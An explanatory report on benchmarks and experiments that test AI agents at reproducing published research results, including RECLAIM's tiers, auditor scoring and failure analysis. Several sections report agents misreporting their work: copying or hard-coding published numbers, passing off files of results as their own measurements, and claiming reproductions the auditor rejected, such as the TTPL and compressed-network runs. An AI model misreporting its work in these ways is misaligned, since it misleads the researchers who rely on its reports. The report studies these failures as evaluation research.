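Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment to test whether agents save people time on real papers. They picked one published result from each of ten machine-learning papers that had won conference awards and ten social-science papers. All the papers had public code and data, and the team expected the computing to take under 45 minutes. Nobody had checked in advance whether the machine-learning results could be reproduced.

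Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, did the reproductions. Each attempted ten papers in a random order, five with an agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting. People without the agent could search the web but not use generative AI. Each session had a three-hour limit.

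Some papers take longer than others, and some people work faster. The analysis allows for both by fitting the equation

log(duration) = *α* + *β* · (1 if working without the agent, 0 otherwise) + paper effect + person effect.

The estimate of *β* was 0.7485. Since *e*^0.7485 is 2.11, sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long as sessions with it. With the small-sample correction the team used, the standard error of 0.092 gives a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio.

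The time limit makes 2.1 an underestimate. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit with no result, while none of the sessions with the agent did. The equation counts those five as three-hour sessions, although finishing would have taken longer. For example, if a paper took 90 minutes with the agent and would have taken six hours without it, the equation would give a ratio of two instead of four.

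Other features of the experiment could have pushed the estimate up. The participants knew which condition they were in, and because they also wrote the study, they may have hoped that the agent would help. With only five people and 20 papers, the result may not hold for other researchers. The experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy. Sessions with the agent matched the published result 18 times out of 25, and sessions without it 15 times. The five timeouts more than account for that difference.

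In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person started it. In every session, participants found it useful for setting up the software, the step that had stopped most agents on the Hard tier in 2024. In the other six sessions, the agent needed some help from the person. In one of these, it estimated that training all 40 of a paper's models would take more than ten days and asked what to do. They agreed to use the trained models the authors had released.

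### Code that someone has already checked

When the benchmark's creators have already run a paper's code successfully, strong agents can now install the libraries, find the right command and read off the result with little or no help. The corrected version, v1.1, also leaves out papers whose data or packages have disappeared.

GPT-5.4 with its highest reasoning setting scored 97.4% on v1.1. In the experiment, the same set-up with a person at hand matched the published result in 72% of sessions. Some of those failures may come from the papers, since a published number can be wrong or its code missing. CORE-Bench also compares an agent's answer with the team's own run, whereas the experiment compared it with the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues found that on RECLAIM's 2025 conference papers, the best agent reproduced only 41% even when the authors had released code, data and weights.

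Solving the Hard tier also doesn't show that an agent can recognise when a paper can't be reproduced. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* includes ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right answer is that reproduction is impossible. Claude Code and Codex got all ten right in every run when they had only the study's files. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not produce it.

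## Tiers set by what authors released: RECLAIM, September 2026

RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues at the University of Illinois released in September 2026, gives the agent whatever each paper's authors published and sets the tier by what they left out. The builders of earlier benchmarks decided what the agent would get by withholding code, deleting parts of it, or picking papers whose code already ran. In RECLAIM, the best agent in each tier reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of papers without weights, and 15% of papers without code.

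### From 3,414 papers to 100

Salunkhe and colleagues began with 3,414 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference that also had preprints, and drew 1,000 of them at random. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 read each paper, picked out its central claim and searched for the artifacts on GitHub, on Hugging Face (a site that hosts models and datasets) and in the supplements submitted to the conference. The agent had to reach the code itself, not just find a promise to release it, and anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as missing.

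The agent fully verified 687 of the papers. A short program then scored each one, adding two points for missing code, one for missing weights, and three for missing data unless the data were a standard public benchmark. Papers with no points went to the *Run* tier, those with one point to *Retrain*, and those with two to *Reimplement*. Papers with neither code nor weights, but with public data, scored three points and also went to Reimplement.

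| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Share of the 687 papers | Papers in RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the released model | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the code, then run the experiment | 13% | 33 |

Another 5% of the 687 lacked something that no agent could replace, and 5% had no central experiment. That left 620 eligible papers.

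At least 77% of the verified papers therefore came with code and data, but only a third also had weights. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 19.5% of papers from three 2024 venues, but it counts only papers that linked to a GitHub repository in the abstract. The 77% excludes the 313 papers that the agent could not fully verify, and would fall to 53% if none of those had released code.

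The search can also miss a gap that the authors never mention. Under its instructions, data counts as missing if only the raw version is public and the experiment needs a processed one. But the crop in the invented leaf paper is unreported, so the search would record that paper's data as available.

The team next estimated how much computing each paper needs in *H100-hours*, or hours on a single H100 GPU. An hour on the older A100 counts as 0.32 H100-hours. Only 20 of the 100 papers in the final set gave enough detail to take the estimate directly from the text. For the rest, the team worked it out from details such as model size or training length.

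The team took a pool of 200 eligible papers, split almost equally between the tiers, and checked each one by hand. It replaced papers that had inaccessible artifacts, depended on a paid service, or needed more than 96 H100-hours. For Reimplement papers, it also had a language model search the web for code that the original search might have missed.

If the tiers had matched the conference's proportions, only about 14 of the 100 papers would have had no code. Equal-sized tiers give a better estimate of the success rate on papers without code, but an agent's average over the 100 papers doesn't estimate its average over the whole conference.

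The released dataset labels the tiers Easy, Medium and Hard, but these labels do not correspond to CORE-Bench's. On a Run paper, labelled Easy, the agent gets code and data but no prepared environment, much as on CORE-Bench's Hard tier. Unlike CORE-Bench's builders, RECLAIM's had not run the code first, which may be one reason their easiest tier remains difficult.

### One paper from claim to target

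A RECLAIM agent has to reproduce only one result from a paper that may contain dozens of experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still tests the paper's central claim, and they fixed this target before any agent started.

One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a way to adapt a model that matches images with text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of numbers that go in with the text prompt. Training normally adjusts such numbers by calculating backwards through the network, but SharpZO only runs the network forwards and learns from how the output changes. The paper claims that its two-stage version of this approach improves prompt tuning.

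The target is an accuracy of 79.42% on the test images of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten categories. The model is a version of OpenAI's CLIP, tuned on 16 labelled examples per category. RECLAIM's entry for the paper records the measure, the value, the test set, the kind of target and the exact settings. The agent sees all except the settings, which it must work out from the paper.

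The agent also gets links to the artifacts, any supplement, and the paper's LaTeX source instead of the PDF. LaTeX is the text that typesetting software turns into a PDF, so the agent sees formulas and tables exactly as the authors typed them, while software that extracts text from a PDF can scramble them. RECLAIM therefore doesn't test whether an agent can read a paper as a PDF, as most people do, which probably makes its tasks slightly easier.

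SharpZO reports that the experiment took 12.7 minutes on an A100, or about 0.07 H100-hours. The agent may use up to 8 H100-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three bands by estimated compute and gave each paper the upper limit of its band, which is 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours.

If a paper states how close a result has to be, RECLAIM uses that tolerance. Otherwise, the result must be within 5% of the published value. SharpZO states no tolerance, so any accuracy from 75.45% to 83.39% counts as a match. The leaf reproducer's 88.7% narrowly failed under CORE-Bench's rule but would pass here, because it is within 5% of 91.4% (86.8% to 96.0%).

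This rule is stricter for some measures than for others. One Reimplement paper reports an accuracy of 97.3%, so a run that reaches 92.5% passes even though it makes almost three times as many errors. One Run paper reports routes 3.25% longer than the best possible route, so a run must get between 3.09% and 3.41% to pass.

The target is a fixed value for 62 of the 100 papers. For another 21, the method has to beat a stated baseline by any margin, so 41% against 40% passes. For 14, the result has to clear a threshold. The last three don't fit any of these groups.

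### How the auditor scores a run

RECLAIM's LLM judge, the auditor, is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It checks the claims in the agent's report by looking for the command that produced each number and comparing the experiment with the target. It can also recompute a result from the saved outputs, but it does not repeat the experiment. It then scores the run from 0 to 10.

| Score | What the run achieved | Verdict |
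|---|---|---|
| 10 | Right experiment, target met, seeds fixed or results averaged | Reproduced |
| 9 | As for 10, but from a single run without a fixed seed | Reproduced |
| 8 | Target met, with minor deviations | Reproduced |
| 7 | Authors' own code, result just outside the tolerance | Partial |
| 6 | Right experiment, result clearly off | Partial |
| 5 | No evaluation code existed; the agent rebuilt the whole test and honestly reported a miss | Not reproduced |
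| 4 | Large deviation, incomplete test or unchecked rewrite | Not reproduced |
| 3 | Right experiment under way, but time or memory ran out before it gave a number | Not reproduced |
| 2 | Code failed early or addressed the wrong task | Not reproduced |
| 1 | No evidence of a real attempt | Unverifiable |
| 0 | Dishonest or untraceable result | Disqualified |

An agent that ran SharpZO's code with fixed seeds and measured 78% would score 10. At 75% it would probably score 7, and at 60% it would score 6.

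A run counts as a reproduction if it scores 8 or more. Of the 73 successful runs, 52 scored exactly 8, so raising the threshold to 9 would cut the success rate over all agents and papers from 18% to 5%. The scores only rank outcomes, so an average of 5 does not mean that an agent half-reproduced the papers.

The auditor can also flag problems with how an agent got its number, rating each one low, medium or high. A single high flag reduces the score to zero, even if the number matches the target. For SharpZO, an agent would get a high flag for copying 79.42% from the paper, writing it into the code as a constant, or reporting a measurement of something easier. 53 runs received a high flag. A program applies the penalty, so the auditor can't waive it. The program also cuts a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor found no proof that the code ran.

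The agents' instructions encourage them to use what the authors published, which may include files of results. An agent that takes the final number from such a file and says so can score at most 4. If it presents the number as its own measurement, it scores 0.

To test the auditor, three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The other four runs never started and count as failures. The auditor's F1 score against the human grades was 0.82 for whether a run had reproduced its paper. PaperBench's judge has almost the same F1, but its mistakes can partly cancel out over a paper's many rubric items, while in RECLAIM a single wrong verdict changes the result for the whole paper.

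Salunkhe and colleagues don't report how many runs the human graders passed. Given the auditor's 73 passes, an F1 of 0.82 is compatible with any number from 51 to 105, which would put the overall success rate between 13% and 26%. If the humans also passed 73, they and the auditor would have passed about 60 of the same runs. Since each run had only one human grader, it is also unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

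### What the four agents reproduced

Salunkhe and colleagues tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model attempted every paper once in the same simple scaffold. The table shows how many papers each agent reproduced.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All 100 | Mean score |
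|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 | 3.03 |
| All agents | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) | 73 of 400 | 4.17 |

All four agents did worst on Reimplement, where Muse Spark led by only one paper. DeepSeek's success rate fell from Run to Retrain, while the other three agents did slightly better on Retrain, so the overall success rates for those two tiers are almost equal.

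MiniMax-M2.7 came last even though the same model was used to choose the targets, so this seems to have given it little advantage. The comparison may slightly understate its ability, because Salunkhe and colleagues ran a version compressed to four bits per weight, which can make a model less accurate.

On Retrain, the agents differed much more in how often they got at least partway than in how often they finished. Muse Spark scored 6 or more on 23 of the 33 papers, DeepSeek on 22 and MiniMax on nine, but the number of full reproductions ranged only from five to nine. DeepSeek and Muse Spark fully reproduced fewer than half of the papers on which they scored at least 6, while MiniMax fully reproduced five of its nine.

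The better agents were therefore more likely to carry out the right experiment, but this led to few additional matches. They may have been no better at finding the last unstated setting, or some of the published numbers may be very hard to match. The pattern is different in Run, where full reproductions ranged from three to 14, so the bottleneck that Salunkhe and colleagues describe may be specific to papers that need training.

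### Which gaps are larger than chance?

With about 33 papers in each tier, a few lucky runs can change a success rate noticeably. Salunkhe and colleagues checked DeepSeek's results with a two-proportion test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance would typically produce if the true rates were equal:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two tiers, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of papers, and *p* is the success rate for both tiers combined. By convention, a *z* above about 1.96 counts as significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

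*p*₁ is 14/34, or 0.412, for Run, and *p*₂ is 4/33, or 0.121, for Reimplement. The combined rate is 18/67, or 0.269. The difference between the tiers is 0.291 and its standard error is 0.108, which gives *z* = 2.7. If DeepSeek were equally good at both tiers, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 1.2%.

For Run and Retrain, the gap is 0.139 and its standard error is 0.116, so *z* is 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. DeepSeek succeeded 14 times on Run and nine times on Retrain, and the test would have found a significant difference only if it had succeeded six times or fewer on Retrain. The benchmark is too small to detect a moderate effect of missing weights, so the result doesn't show that weights make no difference.

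The same test shows no significant difference between Run and Reimplement for any of the other agents. Their *z* values are about 1.2 for Qwen, 1.1 for Muse Spark and 0.4 for MiniMax. Combining all four agents gives 2.9 if their runs on the same paper are independent, but only 1.4 if they always succeed or fail on the same papers. The evidence for a drop on Reimplement therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek, with some support from the other agents' lower scores on that tier.

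### An estimate for the whole conference

An agent let loose on NeurIPS would meet far fewer papers without code than it does in RECLAIM. To estimate DeepSeek's success rate on the conference's mix, each tier's rate can be weighted by its share of the verified papers:

(33 × 41.2% + 44 × 27.3% + 13 × 12.1%) / (33 + 44 + 13) = 30%.

The weights add up to 90 because the calculation leaves out blocked papers and papers without a central experiment. Counting the blocked papers as failures lowers the estimate to 29%. The same calculation gives about 25% for Muse Spark, 15% for Qwen and 12% for MiniMax.

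The 30% estimate is only slightly higher than DeepSeek's 27% on the benchmark itself, because almost half of the eligible papers are in the Retrain tier, where DeepSeek scored close to its average. Chance alone could put the estimate off by about ten points either way.

The papers are also not a random sample of their tiers. Within each band of computing needs, the team took the papers that needed the least computing, but it took a larger share of papers from the high-compute bands than the conference had. The first choice lowers the sample's computing needs and the second raises them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. The tier shares come from the automatic search, since people checked only the 200 papers in the pool.

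### Harder tiers or different papers?

CORE-Bench and the benchmark by Kim and colleagues use the same papers at every difficulty level, but each RECLAIM paper appears in only one tier. A lower score on Reimplement could therefore mean that missing code makes a paper harder to reproduce, or that papers released without code tend to be harder anyway, perhaps because they describe their methods less carefully or report more complicated experiments.

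The average target needs about 4 H100-hours of compute in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Agents did worse on papers that needed more compute. Only one of the 48 agent runs on the 12 papers in the highest compute band succeeded. Eight of those papers are in Reimplement, four in Retrain and none in Run.

Without these 12 papers, the success rate of all agents on Reimplement rises from 10% to 12% or 13%, compared with 23% on Run. DeepSeek's Reimplement rate would be between 12% and 16%, still far below 41%. The most expensive papers therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Removing them may even overcorrect, because Reimplement papers often lack weights as well as code, and having to train a model is part of their difficulty.

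The tiers also differ in their targets. On Run, 24 of the 34 papers have a fixed value to match, compared with 18 of the 33 on Reimplement, where the agent more often has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. Beating a baseline can be easier than matching an exact number, because any margin is enough, so Reimplement could look easier than it is. But the agent usually has to run the baseline too, which gives it a second experiment to get right.

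The line between Run and Retrain is also blurred. SharpZO is in Run because CLIP's weights are public, but its contribution is the tuning, which the agent still has to do. Under the instructions for the original search, a general base model does not count as released weights, which would put SharpZO in Retrain. DeepSeek reproduced the result of another Run paper, on a technique called LayerNorm Scaling, by training two language models from scratch.

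The auditor didn't always apply the definition of Run either. On the paper about CQ-DINO, an object detector, DeepSeek evaluated the released weights and got 46.3%, the published value. The auditor gave the run a 4 because the target's hidden settings described training the detector. Yet the agents were instructed to evaluate released weights instead of retraining when that gives the headline result. If this run had passed, DeepSeek would have had 15 successes on Run.

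Conversely, some Retrain papers need little training. At least six are estimated to need zero GPU-hours, and one target is the bias of a statistical estimator, which may not involve a trained model. These papers end up in Retrain because the scoring formula adds a point for missing weights, apparently even if there were none to release. Similar success rates on the two tiers are not surprising, because some Run papers require training and some Retrain papers barely do.

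The boundary with Reimplement is clearer, since the agent either has the authors' code or doesn't. DeepSeek succeeded on 34% of the papers with code (Run and Retrain combined) and 12% of those without. Gundersen and colleagues, who did the reproductions themselves, also reproduced far more of the studies that shared code. But they too compared different papers, so their results can't rule out the same alternative explanation.

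A direct test would be to hide the code for the 67 papers that have it and run the agents again on the same targets. Any drop in performance would come from the missing code. The test would work best with papers too recent for the models to have seen their code in training.

### What the rates leave uncertain

Memorised code could already affect the comparison between tiers. All four models came out after the papers, so they may have learned some of the released code in training. That would help on Run and Retrain but not on Reimplement, where no code was public. Salunkhe and colleagues accept that this could inflate the rates on the tiers with code, but note that their cluster rarely matches the authors' hardware and software, so a memorised set-up often wouldn't work unchanged.

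Each agent also attempted each paper only once. A second attempt might turn out differently, and RECLAIM has no data on how often this happens. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore don't rank agents whose rates within a tier are close, such as Muse Spark and DeepSeek on Reimplement.

In 76 runs, slightly more than the number that succeeded, the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target. The cause could be a mistake by the agent, a different seed, different hardware or a wrong number in the paper, and nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same cluster to help tell these apart. At the extreme, if the agent was never at fault in these runs, the combined success rates would rise to 40% on Run, 50% on Retrain and 21% on Reimplement. Reimplement would still have the lowest rate, but Retrain would overtake Run.

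The largest gap in RECLAIM is the absence of Claude, GPT and Gemini, which Salunkhe and colleagues left out because of the cost. The results therefore don't show what the strongest agents of 2026 can do. Faisal lists FrontierCS 2 scores for all three families, but they can't be converted into a rate for RECLAIM because FrontierCS 2 doesn't require agents to match a published number.

The simple scaffold may also have lowered some models' rates. Salunkhe and colleagues used it for all four models to keep the comparison fair, but a developer's own tools might raise a model's rate considerably, as Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

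## Where runs fail between reading the paper and matching its result

Salunkhe and colleagues released the logs of their 400 RECLAIM runs and labelled most of the runs by outcome. In about three quarters of the labelled failures, the agent got some code running and usually produced a number. That number missed the target, came from the wrong experiment, or came from code the agent had never checked.

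### Nine labels for 400 runs

After the auditor scored a run, a language model read the log and chose the label that best described the outcome. The table separates papers with released code (the Run and Retrain tiers) from those without it (the Reimplement tier).

| Label | What happened | With code (268 runs) | Without code (132 runs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The right experiment gave a result within the tolerance | 59 | 13 | 72 |
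| Ran, outside tolerance | The right experiment gave a result that missed the target | 61 | 15 | 76 |
| Reimplemented without checking | The agent rewrote all or part of the method and never confirmed any of it against the paper's numbers | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | The agent ran a different experiment from the target | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| Wrong artifact | The agent measured a different model, dataset or data split | 27 | 11 | 38 |
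| Failed before any number | The experiment started but gave no result | – | – | 31 |
| Build failures | Installing and compiling software took up most of the run | – | – | 24 |
| Never launched | The agent read and prepared but did not start the experiment | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Echoed a shipped number | The agent reported a figure from a file in the repository instead of its own | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| No label | | – | – | 28 |

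The three rows with dashes total 62 runs with code and 21 without. The auditor passed 73 runs, but one of them has the "wrong artifact" label. Each run has a single label, so the counts leave out secondary problems. Salunkhe and colleagues re-read 36 runs whose first label was not on the list or contradicted the auditor, and changed most of those labels.

Agents left a rewrite unchecked or ran the wrong experiment in 47% of runs on Reimplement papers, where they had no code, and in 18% of runs on the other papers. Agents with code more often ran the right experiment but missed the target, in 23% of runs compared with 11% for agents without code.

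The two tiers with code also fail differently. More runs missed the tolerance in Retrain (37) than in Run (24), perhaps because training a model gives the result more chances to drift. Wrong artifacts were more common in Run, with 18 against nine in Retrain. These are partly the authors' fault, since on seven papers the released model's description or settings file disagrees with the paper. The repository for TabDPT, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, loads newer weights than the paper used. DeepSeek noticed this, switched to an older release and reproduced the result.

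In one attempt, MiniMax had to write its own code for a paper that came with none, and it did not investigate a low baseline result. The paper reported 65.9% accuracy for its method and 61.4% for a simpler baseline, but the agent's version of the baseline reached 54.2%. That seven-point gap suggested a fault in something both methods share, such as the data or the training settings. The agent printed the two baseline figures one above the other and carried on, and its version of the full method reached only 40.8%.

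Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it against a number in the paper before using much computing time. The logs show agents running the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successes (79%) and 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Most of that difference arises because Reimplement papers have no such script. If none of the 218 runs that used the script was on a Reimplement paper, then agents working on papers with code ran it in 58 of 60 successes and between 77% and 89% of labelled failures. Running the script therefore seems close to necessary for success on papers with code, but most agents that ran it still failed.

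Small trial runs were a weaker sign of success. They appear in 62% of the successes and 49% of the failures.

### Which failures stronger agents avoid

DeepSeek and Muse Spark had the highest success rates in RECLAIM. The table compares their failures with those of Qwen and MiniMax. Each column covers 200 runs.

| Label | Qwen and MiniMax | DeepSeek and Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Reimplemented without checking | 43 | 20 |
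| Wrong experiment | 27 | 19 |
| Failed before any number | 25 | 6 |
| Build failures | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong artifact | 17 | 21 |
| Never launched | 6 | 7 |
| Echoed a shipped number | 5 | 4 |
| Ran, outside tolerance | 23 | 53 |

The stronger pair made fewer unchecked rewrites, had fewer build failures and more often produced a number. The drop in wrong experiments could be due to chance. Near misses more than doubled, so agents that avoided the earlier failures often ran the right experiment but still got the wrong result.

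One model or one computer can greatly affect these counts. Qwen accounts for 19 of the 25 runs in its pair that failed before producing a number. The build failures depend partly on the cluster, because some packages have no ready-made version for its ARM processors. These missing packages caused five of MiniMax's eight build failures on Run papers. DeepSeek ran into the same problem but had only one build failure, partly because it compiled a package from source. On another paper it replaced the missing package with its own version and tested that on a single example, and the auditor disqualified the run.

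How often an agent measured the wrong artifact doesn't follow the ranking. Muse Spark did it 15 times and MiniMax 13, while DeepSeek did it six times and Qwen four. Avoiding this mistake depends less on programming skill than on noticing that the available model is not the one in the paper.

### One run, round by round

Salunkhe and colleagues annotated ten runs in detail. In one, Qwen tries to reproduce a result for TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of points. The TTPL paper reports routes 3.25% longer than the best possible without an optional component called MVDF, and 2.86% longer with it. The target is 3.25%, and 2.86% is outside the tolerance.

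A round is one turn by the model, together with the commands it issues. The run went as follows:

1. In rounds 0 to 9, the agent noted the target, downloaded the authors' code and saw that MVDF is on by default.
2. In rounds 10 to 30, it downloaded the data and dealt with missing folders.
3. In round 31, it ran the authors' test script with MVDF on and got 2.8574%.
4. In round 34, it set MVDF to "False", ran the script again and got exactly the same number.
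5. In round 35, it decided that this looked wrong and found the cause. The script treats any text in that setting as true, including the word "False", so MVDF had stayed on.
6. In round 36, it found in the paper that 3.25% belongs to the version without MVDF, and concluded that this was "exactly what I'm running".
7. In round 40, it found the same bug in a second setting and called it a mistake in its own test.
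8. In round 42, it reported that it had reproduced the paper with a result of 2.86%.

The auditor scored the run 6, a partial result, because the agent had measured a different row of the paper's table. The agent had understood the target, installed the software, run the code and diagnosed the bug, but one round later it reasoned as if the bug did not exist. Fixing how the script reads the setting would have switched MVDF off, and the agent still had 7.6 of its 8 H100-hours left. It also had a reason to accept its result, since shorter routes are better and 2.86% beats the published figure.

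DeepSeek dealt better with a similar fault in the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a technique for training language models. The script changes the technique's name to lower case and then checks for it in upper case, so the technique never switches on. After an early test crashed, DeepSeek found the cause by comparing the repository with the code the authors submitted to the conference. It corrected the name and confirmed that the network's output changed before using any GPU time for training. Its result was 24.93, within 5% of the published 25.76.

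Muse Spark found another silent fault in the code for TAMI, a method for predicting links in a network. The training script accepted a setting of 0.9 but never passed it on, so the model would have trained with 0.5. After the fix, five training runs averaged 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

None of these three faults appears in the PDF, and the two in the TTPL and TAMI code produce no error message. An agent that judges its work by whether the script finishes will miss faults like those two.

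### Unspent GPU hours

A failed RECLAIM run used 29% of its computing budget on average. Across all 400 runs, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available, or 18%. This figure is lower because the agents used the smallest share of the largest budgets.

Some of the time went unspent because the budgets were generous. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the 100 target experiments need about 1,154 H100-hours in total, or 45% of the 2,552 each agent had. But the four agents averaged 472 hours, about 41% of the estimated need, so they probably never ran many of the experiments at full size.

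The shortfall is clearest for the 12 papers that need the most compute, an estimated 54 H100-hours each. Agents had 96 H100-hours per run but used about six. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that compute-heavy papers are also more complicated to reproduce because they more often require a full training run.

About half of the labelled failures come from a wrong experiment, a wrong artifact or an unchecked rewrite, and more computing time would not correct these. It could help with the 76 near misses, because agents could repeat runs with different seeds, but most already had enough time for some repeats. MiniMax's attempt at SemCoT, a method for making language models reason more briefly, reached 39% accuracy against a published figure of about 46%. The agent had about 31 hours left and considered a second experiment that would have taken around 2.1 H100-hours, but decided to report the result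 it had.

Each agent also had at most 300 rounds and a limited context window. These limits may have stopped some runs, and extra GPU hours would not have relieved them. In one run, DeepSeek trained on the broken output of a data converter and was still tracing the converter's fault at round 233. Agents also stop early on other kinds of task. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding programs without seeing their source code, where 97.4% of runs ended before using half their token budget.

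Time seems to matter more in a benchmark that sets the same time limit for every task. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 tasks built from papers in Nature-family journals and gives agents four hours for each. The agents receive the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method, and try to match or beat the published result. In 900 runs by ten agents, 67.8% fell short or had no valid score. Wang and colleagues attributed 24.4% of these failures to insufficient budget or time and 45.1% to a poor choice of method.

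The two benchmarks' findings conflict less than they appear to. RECLAIM bases each budget on an estimate of what the experiment needs, while a four-hour limit is tight for some NatureBench tasks and ample for others. An agent trying to improve a score can always use more time, whereas one reproducing a paper can stop once it matches the result. Agents reproducing a paper should also rarely fail by choosing a poor method, because the paper supplies the method.

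Having the paper may help an agent less than one would expect. While checking their tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow the papers' methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. In the main test, without the papers, it matched or beat the published result on 33. The comparison is rough, because each count comes from a single attempt per task and the agent could use any method in the main test. Still, it suggests that following a published method can be as hard for an agent as finding another that works equally well.

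### What the agents said about their own runs

Each RECLAIM agent ended its run with a report stating whether it had reproduced the result. Salunkhe and colleagues could read this statement in 359 runs, and the agents claimed success in 128 of them. The auditor confirmed 73 successes overall.

The net difference of 55 combines errors in both directions. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions and the auditor confirmed ten, so at least 33 of its claims were wrong by the auditor's standard. Qwen and Muse Spark together claimed 66 and had 36 confirmed, so at least 30 of their claims were also wrong. DeepSeek claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, so it failed to claim at least eight successes, though some of those runs may have lacked a readable report.

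Some disputed claims are not the agent's fault, because the auditor also makes mistakes. The auditor also knows the target's exact settings and the agent does not, so an agent can mistake a different experiment for the right one. Still, at least about half of the 128 claims were wrong, and someone who relied on them would accept many failed reproductions. Agents' stated confidence was also unreliable on CORE-Bench v1.1.

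Muse Spark's attempt at a paper on training compressed networks shows how a false claim can come about. The paper had no code, and its target was 79.01% accuracy at sorting small photographs into ten categories. The agent wrote the paper's rule for updating the weights as it understood it and tested it for two passes through the data. Accuracy was 11.8%, barely better than guessing, while a standard optimiser reached 83.3%. (The agent's code multiplies by the learning rate twice, which may be why it hardly learned.)

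Instead of finding out why, the agent trained the compressed network with the standard optimiser. The network reached 89.26%, and the agent reported success, noting that this beat the target by more than ten points. The auditor disqualified the run because the agent had used the kind of method the paper argues against. As in the TTPL run, the agent treated a better result as a successful reproduction, when a result that far from the published one is a reason to suspect that something in the run differs from the paper.

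### What the PDF leaves out

Some failures start with details the paper never gives. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics against the PDFs of 23 papers, three more than the main benchmark uses. The PDFs fully specified 45.4% of the requirements overall and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing training settings, such as learning rates, made up 26.2% of the gaps.

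An agent can sometimes reproduce a result even when the paper omits a detail, by guessing the detail or finding it in the authors' code. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether agents do better with a fuller record, in a format they call an *agent-native research artifact*. An AI tool uses existing material to build a set of folders for the paper's claims and reasoning, its code and settings, the approaches that failed, and the raw results.

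In the test of understanding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about the 23 PaperBench papers and seven tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. It answered each question twice, once with the structured folders and once with the PDF plus the authors' repository, where one existed. The RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a language model wrote paper-style accounts of their official solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

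In the reproduction test, Sonnet attempted 150 tasks from 15 PaperBench papers, all of which have public repositories. Liu and colleagues removed the expected results from the prompts, and the judge did not know which material the agent had used. Scores are percentages, with hard tasks counting three times as much as easy ones and medium tasks twice as much.

| Test | PDF and any repository | Structured folders |
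|---|---|---|
| All 450 questions | 72.4 | 93.7 |
| PaperBench, general questions (230) | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| PaperBench, settings and other details (115) | 67.8 | 92.6 |
| RE-Bench, general questions (70) | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| RE-Bench, failed approaches (35) | 15.7 | 81.4 |
| Reproduction tasks | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Much of the headline 21-point gain in understanding comes from RE-Bench, where questions about failed approaches require information that the paper-style accounts do not contain. On the PaperBench papers alone, accuracy rose 13 points, from about 82% to 95%.

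Even that gain combines the effects of the new layout and extra information, and the experiment can't separate them. The AI tool built the folders from the PDF, the repository and PaperBench's expert rubric, which contains settings that the paper omits. The agent with the PDF never saw the rubric. PaperBench's general questions are the fairest test of layout, because the PDF should contain their answers. The gain on those questions was seven points, compared with 25 on questions about details such as settings, where the rubric adds the most.

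The same problem affects the reproduction scores, since the judge graded the attempts against rubric requirements. This problem makes the small improvement more informative. The agent had a record that let it answer about 95% of the PaperBench questions, but it satisfied only 64.4% of the weighted requirements. Better information about a paper improved the agent's answers more than its experiments, although the two tests use different questions, papers and scales.

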